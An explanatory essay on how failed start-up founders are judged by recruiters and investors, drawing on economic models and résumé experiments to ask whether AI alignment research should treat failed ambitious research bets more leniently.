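# How failed start-up founders are treated, and what it suggests for failed research bets in AI alignment

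## What counts as a failed start-up and a failed research bet

The stigma of failure is the loss in jobs, money or standing that a person suffers because a past project failed. Economists have studied it among the founders of start-ups, young companies that aim to grow fast. Such companies fail often, and their founders then need a job or money for another attempt. Silicon Valley has a reputation for readily giving them either. Ambitious projects in AI alignment research also fail often, and some people in the field think the researchers behind them get too little credit. Whether the field could learn from the more forgiving start-up markets depends first on what "failure" means in each setting.

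### Alignment research and who pays for it

Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, even once the systems are too capable for people to check their work. It is part of AI safety, which also covers misuse and accidents, though many writers use the two names interchangeably. Many projects are incremental, such as testing a new model for deceptive behaviour or improving a known training method. A research bet is a project that somebody chooses for its large possible payoff although it will probably not work.

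AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ their own safety researchers, generally at the highest salaries in the field. Philanthropic funders support non-profits and independent researchers; a leading one is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Governments fund research through grants and bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and universities pay the professors and doctoral students who work on AI safety. Much of the work happens outside academia. The Transformer article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes young researchers who train, find funding and publish their work within institutions the AI safety community built for itself.

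The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit founded by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, is making a clear research bet. Developers today judge a model mainly by running it on many test inputs and checking the outputs. Such tests can miss rare inputs on which the model would do something disastrous. ARC is looking for mathematical methods that would predict a neural network's behaviour from its internal structure, without relying on samples of its output, and is starting with simplified estimation problems. If the methods worked on a commercial model, its developers could estimate the chance of a catastrophe too rare for any test to reveal. If no such method exists, or if it costs too much to run, years of work will have produced some theorems without making AI safer.

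Funding exists for bets of this kind. In a comment on a post by the AI safety researcher Dan Braun, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving counted about $40 million in grants over the previous year for technical research that uses mathematical methods to seek stronger assurances of safety. That is more than another philanthropic funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, spends, and more than Coefficient Giving spent on its two main calls for proposals in 2023 and 2024. The grantmaker was counting from memory, had not yet paid out or announced all of the grants, and offered these criteria as only one reasonable definition of ambitious work.

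### When a company has failed

Venture capital is money that funds invest in young companies in return for a share of them, expecting most to fail. A company with such backing fails when it closes or when its owners sell it for little, usually judged against the money investors put in. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, a blog post that applies venture-capital thinking to charity, counts a deal as a failure if it returns less than the fund invested, which is true of about 40% of the deals in the figures it reproduces. Other definitions give very different results, and statistics on start-up "success" sometimes count only companies that reach a valuation of a billion dollars. A commenter under *Startup Success Rates Are So Low Because the Rewards Are So Large* points out that some companies that disappoint their investors carry on as perfectly good small or medium-sized businesses, so their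 founders may have no failure to explain to a recruiter.

The post warns against reading a failure rate as a measure of difficulty. It was answering a claim that AI safety organisations must fail even more often than Y Combinator companies because they are harder to build. Y Combinator invests $125,000 in a young company for a share of about 7%, which would be worth $70 million if the company reached a value of a billion dollars. If half of the companies got that far, each investment would return $35 million on average, or 280 times the original amount, ignoring later dilution of the share and other factors. Returns like that would attract more investors and more founders, including founders with weaker ideas, until the success rate fell. Y Combinator's batches have grown from 8 companies to 260. The commenter fairly replied that, at any given level of investment, a harder problem still means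 more failures. A funder who becomes more generous with research bets should likewise expect more failures, and the increase would not by itself show that researchers had become less able.

### When a research bet has failed

A research bet such as ARC's programme can end badly in several ways. Somebody might prove that no method of the kind ARC wants can beat ordinary testing, which would refute the idea. The methods might work on tiny networks without anyone being able to tell whether they would work on large ones, leaving the result inconclusive. They might work, but AI companies might keep using cheaper tests. Or the money might run out, or the main researchers might take other jobs, before anyone knew. Other researchers can learn from a clean refutation that they shouldn't attempt the same thing, but they learn almost nothing from a project abandoned without a write-up.

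Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, give failure a precise meaning in a mathematical model of how scientists choose projects. Each study has an outcome of value *v*, and *v* is zero if the scientist ends up with nothing publishable. Both risk *r* and effort *e* run from 0 to 1. The riskiness of a project is the probability of ending with nothing when the scientist makes a full effort:

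Pr(*v* = 0 | *r*, *e* = 1) = *r*

A project with *r* = 0.8 thus fails four times in five even if the scientist is fully diligent. This definition covers only some of the endings above. A refutation may well be publishable, and a paper that nobody uses counts as a low-value success. Publishability is an even weaker test in a field where researchers can post their own results online. A broader definition suits alignment better: a research bet has failed when work on it has stopped, or its backers have given up on it, without the payoff that justified the risk. Many bets that fail in this sense will still have produced a respectable paper or useful software.

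A research bet has no equivalent of the day a company shuts. Someone has to decide that the bet is over, and informed people can disagree about that for years. On ARC's website, a researcher who first interned there in 2022 described the organisation's theoretical progress in 2025 as the fastest since that internship. The site also links to a series by a former researcher, David Matolcsi, on the obstacles the programme faces. An evaluator (anyone who judges a person after a project ends, such as a recruiter, investor, lender or grantmaker) who met an ARC alumnus today could not tell whether ARC's bet had failed.

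Projects that do harm are a separate matter, and a forgiving attitude to bets that came to nothing need not extend to them. *Hits- or misses-based giving*, a post on philanthropic risk, says that when a technology start-up fails, nothing happens except that investors may lose their money. This understates the harm to employees and customers, but limited liability does mean that a company can never be worth less than nothing to its shareholders. A reply to *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* makes the same point and adds that work on AI risk can do more harm than good, for example by spreading dangerous information or intensifying competition between AI companies.

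### Three causes of failure, and who can see them

Any of these endings can result from a wrong idea, poor execution, or bad luck or timing. A start-up may offer a product nobody wants, its founders may quarrel and ship a good product a year late, or investors may abandon the whole industry just when the company needs cash. In research, the central conjecture may be false, the team may waste a year on a badly designed experiment, or it may lose its funding through bad luck. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, its charitable fund collapsed too, and alignment researchers lost grants for reasons unrelated to their work.

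Outsiders can see a shock of that size because it hits many projects at once. They can sometimes see that an idea was wrong, if the team publishes the refutation. Execution is much harder to observe. Gross and Bergstrom note that colleagues and bosses can see a scientist's effort but the wider scientific community, which decides on reputations, cannot, and that a CV lists neither hours worked nor risky projects that collapsed. They make an exception for very large undertakings such as space exploration, where coordinating a huge team makes effort visible to everyone. Most alignment projects are too small for that exception to apply. But the field is also small, so its evaluators may know a candidate's former colleagues and see more than a stranger would, though they are not neutral judges. One participant in the discussion of Braun's post guessed that only a few dozen people can seriously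 assess the more ambitious proposals, and added that those people tend to have strong opinions and favourite directions of their own.

People easily mistake bad timing for a bad idea. Khanduja and Buck, in *Venture Capital Has Lessons for Government and Philanthropy*, describe how the biochemist Katalin Karikó struggled for decades to get mRNA research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Reviewers thought the work too risky, and her university demoted her more than once. That work later made the Covid-19 vaccines possible. Her case shows that competent evaluators can get the cause wrong while a project is still going badly, but it can't show how often rejected ideas turn out to be right, because it is famous for having ended well.

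### The argument for copying start-up markets

Written out as premises, the case for treating failed alignment researchers like failed founders runs as follows:

1. Some start-up markets do not punish founders for failing.
2. Because they do not, more people are willing to try.
3. Alignment needs more attempts of this kind.
4. So employers and funders in alignment should copy the practice.

The first premise is a factual claim about start-ups. Direct evidence includes founders' careers after their companies close, the terms on which investors back them again, and studies that send employers invented applications, some from former founders and some not. The premise is less certain than people often assume. In a Time essay, a writer with experience of start-up circles recalled many panels on celebrating failure, at a time when everyone nearby claimed to be thriving and admitting failure was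 very hard.

Testing the second premise requires cases in which the penalty for failure changed, for instance through a reform of bankruptcy law, and a count of who started companies before and after. Comparing Silicon Valley with somewhere more cautious is not enough, since bold people may move to Silicon Valley. For science, *Unusual social processes that could be (or are being) trialled today* quotes a proposal by Michael Nielsen and Kanjun Qiu that rests on the same mechanism. Universities would pay more than $300,000 to academics who fail to get tenure, a permanent post, so that younger researchers dare to aim higher. The payment improves the fallback, meaning the job, income or funding a person can expect if the project fails. Financial loss may not be the only deterrent, however. *How do we create a culture of ambition* describes how its author gave up an ambitious path because of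 declining mental health, and mentions others whom the feeling of failure had driven to burnout.

The third premise depends on a technical judgement about alignment, so data on start-ups cannot settle it. *The Field of AI Alignment* claims that most researchers in the field choose tractable problems over the ones that matter. *There should be more alignment-driven startups* calls for people to found ambitious safety companies, knowing that most will fail. Braun, in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, wishes the typical AI safety researcher chose far more ambitious problems, and thanks those who tried directions that have not worked out, provided their efforts were not likely to do harm. His examples of valuable ambitious work include deep learning theory and agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers).

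Several people who replied to Braun rejected the premise. One could not name any ambitious direction that deserved more encouragement, and thought that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, had probably hurt the field by absorbing people who could have done something better. Another argued that trying to be ambitious often makes research worse, because it turns people away from interesting questions that they do not yet know how to scale up. Settling the disagreement would require comparing what ambitious and incremental projects have delivered, and the ambitious ones may need decades.

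Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if alignment evaluators currently punish failed bets. Braun believes that jobs and funding are both biased against ambition. His claim about jobs met little resistance, since many of them are at AI companies with pressing problems of their own. He guesses that Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, could earn at least ten times as much by joining one. On funding, a sceptic replied that Byrnes has funding for his work, and the $40 million from Coefficient Giving partly supports the sceptic. But this evidence concerns a bias against proposing ambitious work, which is different from a penalty after it fails. Measuring that penalty would require following researchers after their projects ended to see who hired or funded them.

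Others have argued for this conclusion, mostly in related cases. Khanduja and Buck apply it to science as a whole. They want members of the US Congress to demand that half of all NIH projects fail, because they think a perfect record means timid projects or exaggerated results. *AI safety undervalues founders*, by an author who helped to build the training programme MATS, says that founders have much lower status in AI safety than in mainstream technology and recommends backing many ideas in the hope of a few large successes. The post is about all founders, whether or not their organisations fail. A commenter under *Starting a company is like chewing glass* comes closer, tentatively suggesting that people should be more understanding when a safety lab's past research agenda turns out to have been wrong, because nobody really knows how to solve the problem.

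The most damaging reply to the MATS author is that AI safety has no market to correct it. A start-up that makes something useless eventually runs out of customers and money, however much people admire its founder. An AI safety organisation can keep going on work that helps nobody, so more depends on the judgement of the people who run it. Sam Altman, who ran Y Combinator before he led OpenAI, gives a different reason for care in *Researchers and Founders*. He was surprised by how much the best founders and the best researchers differ on average, even in self-belief, which he had expected to find in great people everywhere. If he is right, a practice that brings out good founders may not bring out good researchers.

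## What a failure tells an evaluator about a person

An evaluator may have good reason to mark someone down for a failed project, because success depends partly on ability, so a failure is some evidence of low ability. The strength of that evidence depends on what the person was attempting, which the evaluator often doesn't know. Several economists have used this ignorance to explain the stigma of failure. Their explanation bears on the first premise of the case for copying start-up markets, because it implies that a place can be forgiving without anyone in it being generous, and that a harsh place can stay harsh even though everyone there would gain from a change.

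### Updating on a failure

Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking that someone is able with probability *q*. Able people fail at a certain project with probability *a*, and everyone else fails at it with probability *b*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new estimate:

Pr(able | failure) = *qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*)

The numerator is the proportion of people who are able and fail, and the denominator is the proportion who fail. Equivalently, a failure multiplies the odds that the person is able by *a*/*b*. A failure is therefore forgivable when able people fail almost as often as everyone else, and a high failure rate alone does not excuse it.

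The following illustration uses invented numbers. Half of all people are able, and each person does one project, which is either risky or safe.

| | Risky project | Safe project |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of able people | 30% | 95% |
| Success rate of the rest | 10% | 60% |
| Success rate overall | 20% | 77.5% |
| Estimated chance of being able, after a success | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Estimated chance of being able, after a failure | 0.44 | 0.11 |

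For the risky project, *a* is 0.70 and *b* is 0.90, so a failure lowers the estimate only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.45), or 0.44. For the safe project, *a* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.40. A failure there lowers the estimate from 0.50 to 0.025/(0.025 + 0.20), or 0.11, because few able people fail at something that easy.

### When the evaluator can't see the risk

A recruiter may know that an applicant's company closed but not whether its plan was bold or just bad. The recruiter then has to judge the failure by what founders usually attempt. Founders know this, so they will consider how each project would make them look. Economists use the term "career concerns" for the effect that wanting to look capable to future evaluators has on people's choices today.

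Suppose that evaluators see only whether a project succeeded. People do not know whether they are able, so each expects to succeed 20% of the time with the risky project and 77.5% of the time with the safe one. Their future income is 100 times the evaluator's estimate. Each project also has an expected payoff, such as profit, separate from its effect on their reputation.

In the first case, everyone takes risks and evaluators know it, so a success brings a future income of 75 and a failure 43.75. Someone who takes the risky project can expect 0.20 × 75 + 0.80 × 43.75 = 50. Someone who secretly plays safe can expect 0.775 × 75 + 0.225 × 43.75 = 67.97, because evaluators mistake an easy success for a hard one. Playing safe therefore adds 18.0 to expected future income. Risk-taking is stable if the risky project's own expected payoff exceeds the safe one's by more than that, because nobody then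 wants to switch.

If everyone plays safe, a success brings 61.29 and a failure 11.11. The expected value of playing safe is again 50. Someone who tries the risky project can expect only 0.20 × 61.29 + 0.80 × 11.11, or 21.15, because the project will probably fail and evaluators will assume the person failed at something easy. Nobody will accept that loss of 28.9 for a smaller gain in the project's own payoff, so playing safe is also stable.

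So if the risky project's advantage lies between 18.0 and 28.9, the same people can settle into either pattern. Each is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing course alone. Average future income is 50 in both, since evaluators are right on average, so the safe pattern is worse because it loses the risky project's extra payoff.

In the safe world, only 11% of failed applicants are able, so an employer who paid them, out of kindness, as if the figure were 44% would lose money. This is awkward for anyone who hopes evaluators can just decide to be more forgiving, because the evaluators in the example already treat people correctly, given what people do.

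The safe pattern may be easier to break than it looks. If the risky project's advantage is 25, it becomes the better choice for everyone once about 7% of people take risks and evaluators realise this. If the advantage is 20, the threshold is about 22%. A few risk-takers make a large difference because they fail much more often than other people, so they make up a large part of the failed group. The first risk-takers still lose out, though, because evaluators have not yet noticed the change.

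Career concerns also affect some people more than others. If future income were 20 times the estimate instead of 100, as it might be for someone close to retirement, both limits would fall to a fifth of their size, 3.6 and 5.8.

The trap disappears if evaluators can see which project a person chose. The risky project then gives an expected future income of 0.20 × 75 + 0.80 × 43.75, and the safe one 0.775 × 61.29 + 0.225 × 11.11. Both come to 50, because an evaluator who reasons correctly can't expect the result to raise or lower their estimate on average. Since reputation no longer favours either project, any positive advantage makes the risky one worth choosing. If each person has only a 50% chance of meeting an evaluator who can see the choice, the two limits still fall by half, to 9.0 and 14.4. An advantage of 20 would then rule out the safe pattern.

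### What a forgiving market costs its investors

The best-known published version of this argument concerns how start-ups raise money. Landier (2003), in *Start-up Financing*, defines the stigma of failure as the difference between what a successful and a failed entrepreneur can earn afterwards. He adds to a line of work on career concerns that the economist Bengt Holmström began. His assumptions about ability are starker than those in the example: bad entrepreneurs always fail, so a single success proves that someone is good. If *θ* is the proportion of good entrepreneurs, *p* the overall failure rate and *y* what a good entrepreneur's work is worth to an employer, then

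stigma = *y*(1 − *θ*)/*p*

The more common failure is, the less stigma a person faces for failing. If half of entrepreneurs are good and the good ones fail 20% of the time, *p* is 0.6 and the stigma is 0.83*y*. If the good ones fail 80% of the time, *p* is 0.9 and the stigma drops to 0.56*y*.

In Landier's model, entrepreneurs choose between a risky and a safe strategy, and investors see the choice but later employers do not. He finds the same two stable patterns, under a condition of the same form as in the example. Both patterns are possible when the increase in expected value from choosing the risky strategy, divided by the increase in the chance of failure, lies between the stigma in the risky world and the stigma in the safe one. In the example, the risky project's advantage divided by 0.575 has to lie between 31.25 and 50.18, so the advantage itself has to lie between 18.0 and 28.9.

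In Landier's model, stigma also weakens the founder's bargaining position with the investor. Once a project is under way, the investor can threaten to withhold more money, and the founder can threaten to leave. The founder's threat is more credible when their fallback, which Landier calls the exit option, is better. Stigma makes the fallback worse, because a founder who leaves enters the job market as a failure. Since the two sides split the gains from continuing equally, each dollar that stigma takes off the value of the exit option moves 50 cents from the founder to the investor.

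When stigma is high, founders are afraid to leave, and an ordinary bank loan paid out at the start works well. The lender needn't understand the technology, and the founder works hard to avoid having to ask for more. When stigma is low, investors have to protect themselves, so they learn the technology, take rights of control and hand over the money in stages. Landier identifies these as the typical features of venture capital. They have drawbacks, because expertise is expensive and founders with less money up front put in less effort. The risky pattern is better overall only if its projects are worth enough to outweigh these drawbacks. Landier also finds that, in sectors that are not too risky, the best bankruptcy law imposes some penalty on failed founders. The penalty itself is pure waste, but fear of it makes founders keep their side of the bargain.

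In this model, then, investors have to watch founders more closely where failure is forgiven. Someone who copied Silicon Valley's leniency without its close supervision would be copying only half of the arrangement. Landier built the model to explain why venture capital is more common in the United States than in Europe, so its fit with that pattern is not independent evidence for it. There is also a slip in the prediction the paper offers for testing. It says that later payments grow relative to the first one as stigma rises, but the analysis just before it implies the opposite.

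### Where the person failed

Evaluators can also learn about a person's ability from the fact that they are looking for a job. *Entrepreneurship in Equilibrium* (Gromb and Scharfstein, 2002) compares people who fail in a start-up with people who fail while running a new venture inside an established company. In both cases the backers find out whether the manager was good, while outsiders do not. The established company has other jobs to offer, so it keeps the good managers whose ventures failed and lets the bad ones go. A venture capitalist has no such jobs, so both good and bad founders end up on the job market.

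If half of managers are good, and good managers succeed 30% of the time while bad ones never do, then a failed founder has a 0.35/(0.35 + 0.50), or 41%, chance of being good. Someone whom an established company chose not to keep has no chance of being good. The two may have failed at identical projects, but their chances differ because of a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who entered them and not from what happened to them there. The zero chance assumes that the company always has a suitable job for a good manager. Real companies close whole divisions and lose good people, so an evaluator should give a higher estimate to an applicant whose entire department was closed. Gromb and Scharfstein note that their argument requires only that the people companies let go have worse prospects than failed founders.

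This model can also have two stable patterns, even though nobody in it chooses between a risky and a safe project. Where most new ventures are start-ups, many decent failed founders are looking for work. Companies can easily hire them, so they gain little from running ventures internally to learn which of their own staff are good. This favours start-ups, which keeps the supply of failed founders high. Where most ventures are internal, the outside market contains hardly anyone worth hiring, so companies have good reason to keep ventures in-house. If recruiters can't tell failed founders from applicants whose internal ventures failed, they will rate the founders lower because of the other applicants. With the numbers above and only a fifth of ventures organised as start-ups, an applicant from a failed venture of unknown type would have a 0.12 probability of being good.

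Better job prospects after failure may also make founders work less hard. In their basic model, Gromb and Scharfstein assume that a failed founder's next job pays nothing above the minimum. When they drop that assumption, founders put in less effort the more easily they can find a well-paid job after failing. Each new start-up improves the job market for failed founders and so slightly weakens the incentives of all other founders. There can then be more start-ups than would maximise the industry's profits. Gromb and Scharfstein prove this only for an extreme case, in which almost all managers are good and companies have no bargaining power over them, so the result shows that the problem is possible but is little evidence of how common it is. It still complicates the second premise of the case for copying start-up markets, because the job prospects that persuade people to attempt something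 difficult may also reduce how hard they work at it.

### Credit after several failures

Being able to try again changes which project a founder should start with. Schumacher, Gerling and Kowalik (2015), in *Entrepreneurial Risk Choice and Credit Market Equilibria*, study a founder who needs a bank loan for each attempt and can start again after a failure. The risky project has the lower expected value, so she should choose the safe one if she has only one chance. If she has several, she should start with the risky project, because success earns her a larger prize and failure still leaves her the safe project to try. In the example at the start of this section, by contrast, the risky project had to be the better choice even for a single attempt.

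Neither the founder nor the banks know whether she is talented. In this model a talented founder never fails at the safe project, so one failure at it proves that she lacks talent, and banks stop lending to her. Failures at the risky project lower the estimated probability that she is talented more gradually. *Entrepreneurial Risk Choice and Credit Market Equilibria* (Gerling, Kowalik and Schumacher, 2010), a working-paper version of the same model, includes a case in which 95% of founders are talented and a talented founder fails at the risky project 30% of the time. Its formula gives a probability of 0.88 after one risky failure and 0.73 after two. The best plan in this case is to try the risky project up to twice, then turn to the safe project if both attempts fail.

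Whether banks will finance that plan depends on who can see how risky her earlier projects were. The table lists the possible outcomes in that case and gives the expected total payoff as a multiple of one project's cost.

| Who sees the risk of past projects | Possible outcomes | Expected total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank | Two risky attempts, then the safe project | 1.841 |
| Only the bank that made the loan | The same plan | 1.841 |
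| | One risky attempt, then the safe project | 1.781 |
| | The safe project, with no loan after a failure | 1.412 |
| No bank | Three risky attempts, then no more loans | 1.838 |

When all banks can see how risky a founder's project was, competition between them lets her borrow again on fair terms after it fails. If only her own bank can see the risk, and the other banks expect founders to begin with the safe project, those banks take any failure as proof that she lacks talent and refuse her. Her own bank knows the project was risky, but it has no competitors and can charge so much for the next loan that she gains almost nothing from a second chance. She therefore chooses the safe project first, as the other banks expected.

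She can be better off when no bank can supervise her. With these numbers, she will then always choose the risky project, and banks know it. They therefore cannot conclude from a failure that she failed at something easy, and they lend to her again. With other numbers, two patterns are possible here too. The finding qualifies the hopeful result about partial visibility in the earlier example, where evaluators who could see the choice paid people what they were worth. Schumacher and colleagues show that when only one evaluator has the information, it may instead give that evaluator power over the person who failed. A researcher could be in a similar position if a former boss is the only one who knows how hard the project was and also the only one likely to fund the next attempt.

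One remedy is for banks to share what they know. A register that lists only bankruptcies may not be enough, because it doesn't distinguish between failures. If it also lists the interest rates on past loans, other banks can guess that a high-rate loan financed a risky project. Gerling and colleagues noted in 2010 that American credit registers recorded success or failure but not the terms of the loan. Publishing the rates can make the best plan feasible, but the bad outcome remains possible.

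Schumacher and colleagues also doubt that advice to founders would help. The European Commission had tried to reduce stigma by encouraging entrepreneurs to take more risk, but in the model, founders would be foolish to do so unless lenders changed their policy at the same time.

### More than one kind of ability

All these models rank people on a single scale. An able person is at least as good as anyone else at every task, and a failure can only lower the evaluator's estimate of someone's ability. Canidio and Legros (2021), in *Task Discretion, Labor-market Frictions, and Entrepreneurship*, call this vertical talent and contrast it with horizontal talent, where different people are better at different kinds of task. If talent is horizontal, failing at one kind of task can raise the evaluator's estimate of how good the person is at another.

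Here is an example with invented numbers. Half of people suit exploratory work, and they succeed at it 90% of the time and at routine work 50% of the time. The other half suit routine work, and they succeed at it 80% of the time and at exploratory work 20% of the time. An employer who knows nothing about a person should assign routine work, which will succeed 65% of the time. If someone has tried exploratory work and failed, the chance that they suit it is only 11%, so the employer can assign them routine work and expect success 77% of the time. The failed explorer is therefore more valuable than an untested applicant, and almost exactly as valuable as a successful explorer whom the employer keeps on exploratory work. Someone who fails at routine work also becomes more valuable, because the employer now knows to try them on exploratory work, where they have a 70% chance of success.

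The good news depends on the employer having both kinds of work to offer. If an evaluator hires only explorers, a failure at exploration is still just as damaging, because it lowers the chance of success at the next exploratory project from 55% to 28%.

Canidio and Legros use this idea to explain why people start companies. An employer often has to give up some output now to find out what a worker is best at. If workers can easily move to a rival, the rival shares the benefit of what the employer learns, so the employer keeps them on the task that produces the most now. Some people then become founders so they can choose their own tasks and discover their strengths. When they return to employment, they earn more than people who never left. Where changing jobs is hard, employers keep more of the benefit and allow more experimenting. Founders there are mostly people with an exceptionally good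 idea or no job offer, and they are less likely to pick the tasks that teach them most. When they return to employment, they earn less than people who never left.

The same failure can thus raise or lower someone's pay, depending on how fluid the job market is. As support, Canidio and Legros note that the United States has a more fluid job market and more entrepreneurs than most of Europe, while its employees have less say over how they do their work (the country ranked 14th of 22 in an OECD survey). The comparison is rough, as they acknowledge, because these economies differ in many other ways.

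A single scale also leaves out reasons for rejecting a founder that are unrelated to ability. An employer may think an applicant very capable and still expect that person to resent having a boss, or to leave soon to start another company. In résumé experiments, which use invented applications, recruiters worry more about this kind of fit than about ability. If so, explaining to a recruiter that the failed project was risky would not address the recruiter's main concern.

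### Do evaluators reason like this?

In these models, evaluators know how often able and less able people fail at each kind of project, and what most people attempt. Few can know this well. If an evaluator in the first example applied Bayes' rule correctly but thought able people succeed at the risky project 60% of the time instead of 30%, they would put the probability that a person who failed is able at 0.31 instead of 0.44. Evaluators who underestimate how hard a project was will therefore be too harsh even if their reasoning is sound, and it is easy to underestimate the difficulty of projects nobody has tried before.

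The correct figures can also change. Zunino et al., who study how investors judge founders who have failed, note that starting a company has become cheaper and that failure rates have risen as more people try. An evaluator needs to know why the rates rose. If capable people are now testing bolder ideas, a failure is weaker evidence about a founder than it used to be. If the newcomers are on average less able, a failed founder is more likely to be one of them, and the estimate of that founder's ability should fall.

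Most of these models also assume that people do not know how able they are. Landier (2001) states explicitly in *Start-up Financing*, the earliest version of his paper, that entrepreneurs have no information about their own ability beforehand. In practice many founders must have some idea, so their choice of project would itself be informative. If in the first example able people all took risks and everyone else played safe, a failure would raise the estimate from 0.50 to 0.64. This could not last, because the less able would have good reason to take risks too, since even a failure would make them look able. So private knowledge of one's ability may reduce the stigma of failure, but how much depends on how easily others can imitate the able.

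A more basic objection is that stigma may be a social penalty for breaking norms rather than an inference about the person. *Stigma and business failure* (Simmons et al., 2014) treats it this way. On this view, people expect entrepreneurs to behave in certain ways and disapprove of those who don't, who then find it harder to do business again. Such a penalty need not depend on ability, so an evaluator might impose it even on someone whom everyone knows to be competent and unlucky.

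The two explanations call for different remedies, and researchers can tell them apart. If evaluators are inferring ability, showing them credible evidence that a failed project was a long shot should shrink the penalty, and evaluators who know the field well should be more lenient about risky failures than those who don't. If evaluators are enforcing a norm, that evidence should make little difference, and the penalty should vary with how the people around them regard failure.

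## How recruiters respond to former founders

Founders whose companies have closed usually have to look for a job, and the first person to evaluate them is often a recruiter who has only their résumé. Comparing real founders with other applicants reveals little about how recruiters think, because the two groups differ in other ways too. Résumé experiments avoid this problem by using invented applicants who differ in only one feature. If the gap in callbacks (invitations to a first interview or conversation) is too large to be chance, employers must be reacting to that feature.

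These experiments can measure two penalties. The founding penalty is how much worse applicants do for having started a company, whether it failed or succeeded. The failure penalty is how much worse founders of failed companies do than founders of successful ones. Only the failure penalty is a stigma of failure. Both make it harder for founders to go back to a regular job, so both could discourage people from starting a company. But if employers object to founders in general, they would still turn them away even if they stopped holding failure against them.

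### Failed and successful founders compared

Botelho and Chang (2023), in *The Evaluation of Founder Failure and Success by Hiring Firms*, compared failed founders, successful founders and people who had never founded a company. Having all three groups let them separate the penalty for failing from the penalty for having been a founder. They applied for 2,400 entry-level software engineering jobs in Austin, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles, New York and San Francisco, and randomly chose which version of an early-career candidate each employer saw. They also varied whether the first name suggested a man or a woman. They registered their question and design in advance, which limited their freedom to pick a flattering analysis later.

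The regressions in Botelho and Chang's appendix imply the following callback rates.

| Applicant | All employers | Employers over 10 years old | Employers 10 years old or younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never founded a company | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| Founded a company that failed | 16% | 14% | 19% |
| Founded a company that succeeded | 11% | 7% | 16% |

Founders as a group received 43% fewer callbacks than non-founders. A failed founder would have to apply for three jobs, and a successful founder for more than four, to get as many callbacks as a non-founder gets from two. If employers were indifferent to whether applicants had founded a company, chance would produce gaps this large between founders and non-founders less than once in a thousand experiments. The gap between failed and successful founders is smaller, at about 5 percentage points, but is also unlikely to be due to chance, since its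 standard error is roughly 1.7 points if each version of the application went to about 800 employers.

In this experiment, recruiters responded much less favorably to former founders than to non-founders, but they preferred failed founders to successful ones. In Landier's model, successful founders always do better than failed ones.

Recruiters did not prefer the successful founder, as they would have if they had treated a company's fate mainly as evidence of ability. Botelho and Chang, who interviewed recruiters after the experiment, conclude that worries about fit and commitment mattered more. Recruiters doubted that a former founder would settle into an ordinary job and stay in it. Success plausibly makes both doubts worse. Someone whose company succeeded has good reason to start another, while someone whose company failed may be glad of a steady salary. Recruiters may also find it odd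 that a successful founder wants an entry-level job, so the ranking might be different for senior posts.

Recruiters may still have taken ability into account. Success can raise a recruiter's estimate of a founder's ability but also the fear that the founder will leave, and callbacks show only the combined effect. The 5-point gap would appear if success added 3 points for ability and subtracted 8 for doubts about commitment, or if it added nothing and subtracted 5. In the first case, recruiters do mark founders down for failing, but they mark successful founders down more for seeming likely to leave. A study could isolate the effect of failure by inventing applicants who had been ordinary employees of failed and successful start-ups, since recruiters have less reason to suspect them of wanting to be their own boss.

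Botelho and Chang trace the founding penalty to older employers, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the penalty itself. The penalty for successful founders was 7 points smaller at young companies than at old ones, which is significant only at the lenient 10% level. For failed founders it was 3 points smaller, with a standard error of 4, so the difference could easily be zero. Even at young companies, failed founders were an estimated 6 points below non-founders. The data therefore give only faint support to the idea that young technology companies are the friendliest employers for failed founders.

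The regressions in the appendix compare only how often employers in each of the six cities replied to applicants in general, and San Francisco was within a percentage point of Austin. They don't test whether San Francisco employers were more lenient towards founders than employers elsewhere, as Silicon Valley's reputation would suggest. Splitting 800 failed founders among six cities would also leave too few in each for a precise answer.

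### Whether the penalty falls only on men

In another American experiment, Kacperczyk and Younkin (2022), in *A Founding Penalty*, found that having founded a company sharply reduced a man's chance of an interview but had no comparable effect for a woman. They sent more than 1,200 applications for marketing and human-resources jobs at medium-sized and large companies in 12 US cities, according to London Business School's *The founding penalty*. Half of the applicants had founded a company with a few employees, which was meant to distinguish them from people who only worked for themselves.

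According to the University of Oregon's Lundquist College of Business, where Younkin taught, each candidate in an early version of the study was a white 27-year-old graduate who had worked for a few years at a large company and been promoted once. The candidate then either joined a mid-sized firm or started a company, and applied for a new job two years later. Every employer received one application from a founder and one from a non-founder, so differences in how readily employers responded to applicants affected both groups equally.

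Founders were 35% less likely to get an interview. Among founders, 13% of women and 7% of men received a callback. Younkin argues that people don't think of women as founders, so they don't attach the usual suspicions to them. Kacperczyk adds that people often see a woman's company as a lifestyle choice, perhaps made while raising a family, and expect her to return to ordinary work. If they are right, women escape the penalty because employers take their companies less seriously, not because employers are tolerant of founders.

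In Botelho and Chang's experiment, by contrast, men and women did about equally well. The two results conflict less than they seem to. Botelho and Chang estimated that the penalty for failure was 4 points smaller for women founders than for men. The standard error was also 4 points, so the true difference could be anything from a slightly larger penalty for women to none at all. The occupations also differ. Recruiters told Botelho and Chang that employers were actively seeking female engineers, and one said his clients would pay a premium for them. Such demand could offset other disadvantages, at least at the first stage.

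Younkin had suggested that information technology had no founding penalty because demand for workers there was so high. The 43% gap that Botelho and Chang found in software engineering is hard to reconcile with that.

Kacperczyk and Younkin followed their experiment with a survey in which hiring managers rated invented candidates on qualities such as being a team player and being easy to manage. Founders scored worse on all of them. Asked how strongly they would recommend an interview, on a seven-point scale, respondents gave non-founders an average of 5.73 and founders 5.40, a difference that was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The gap between female founders (5.89) and male founders (4.86) was about three times as large. In a small informal replication, with 188 usable responses from people with some hiring experience, founders did not score significantly lower overall,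 but male founders scored about 0.4 points lower than male employees. That fits the original pattern, though such a small sample adds only modest support.

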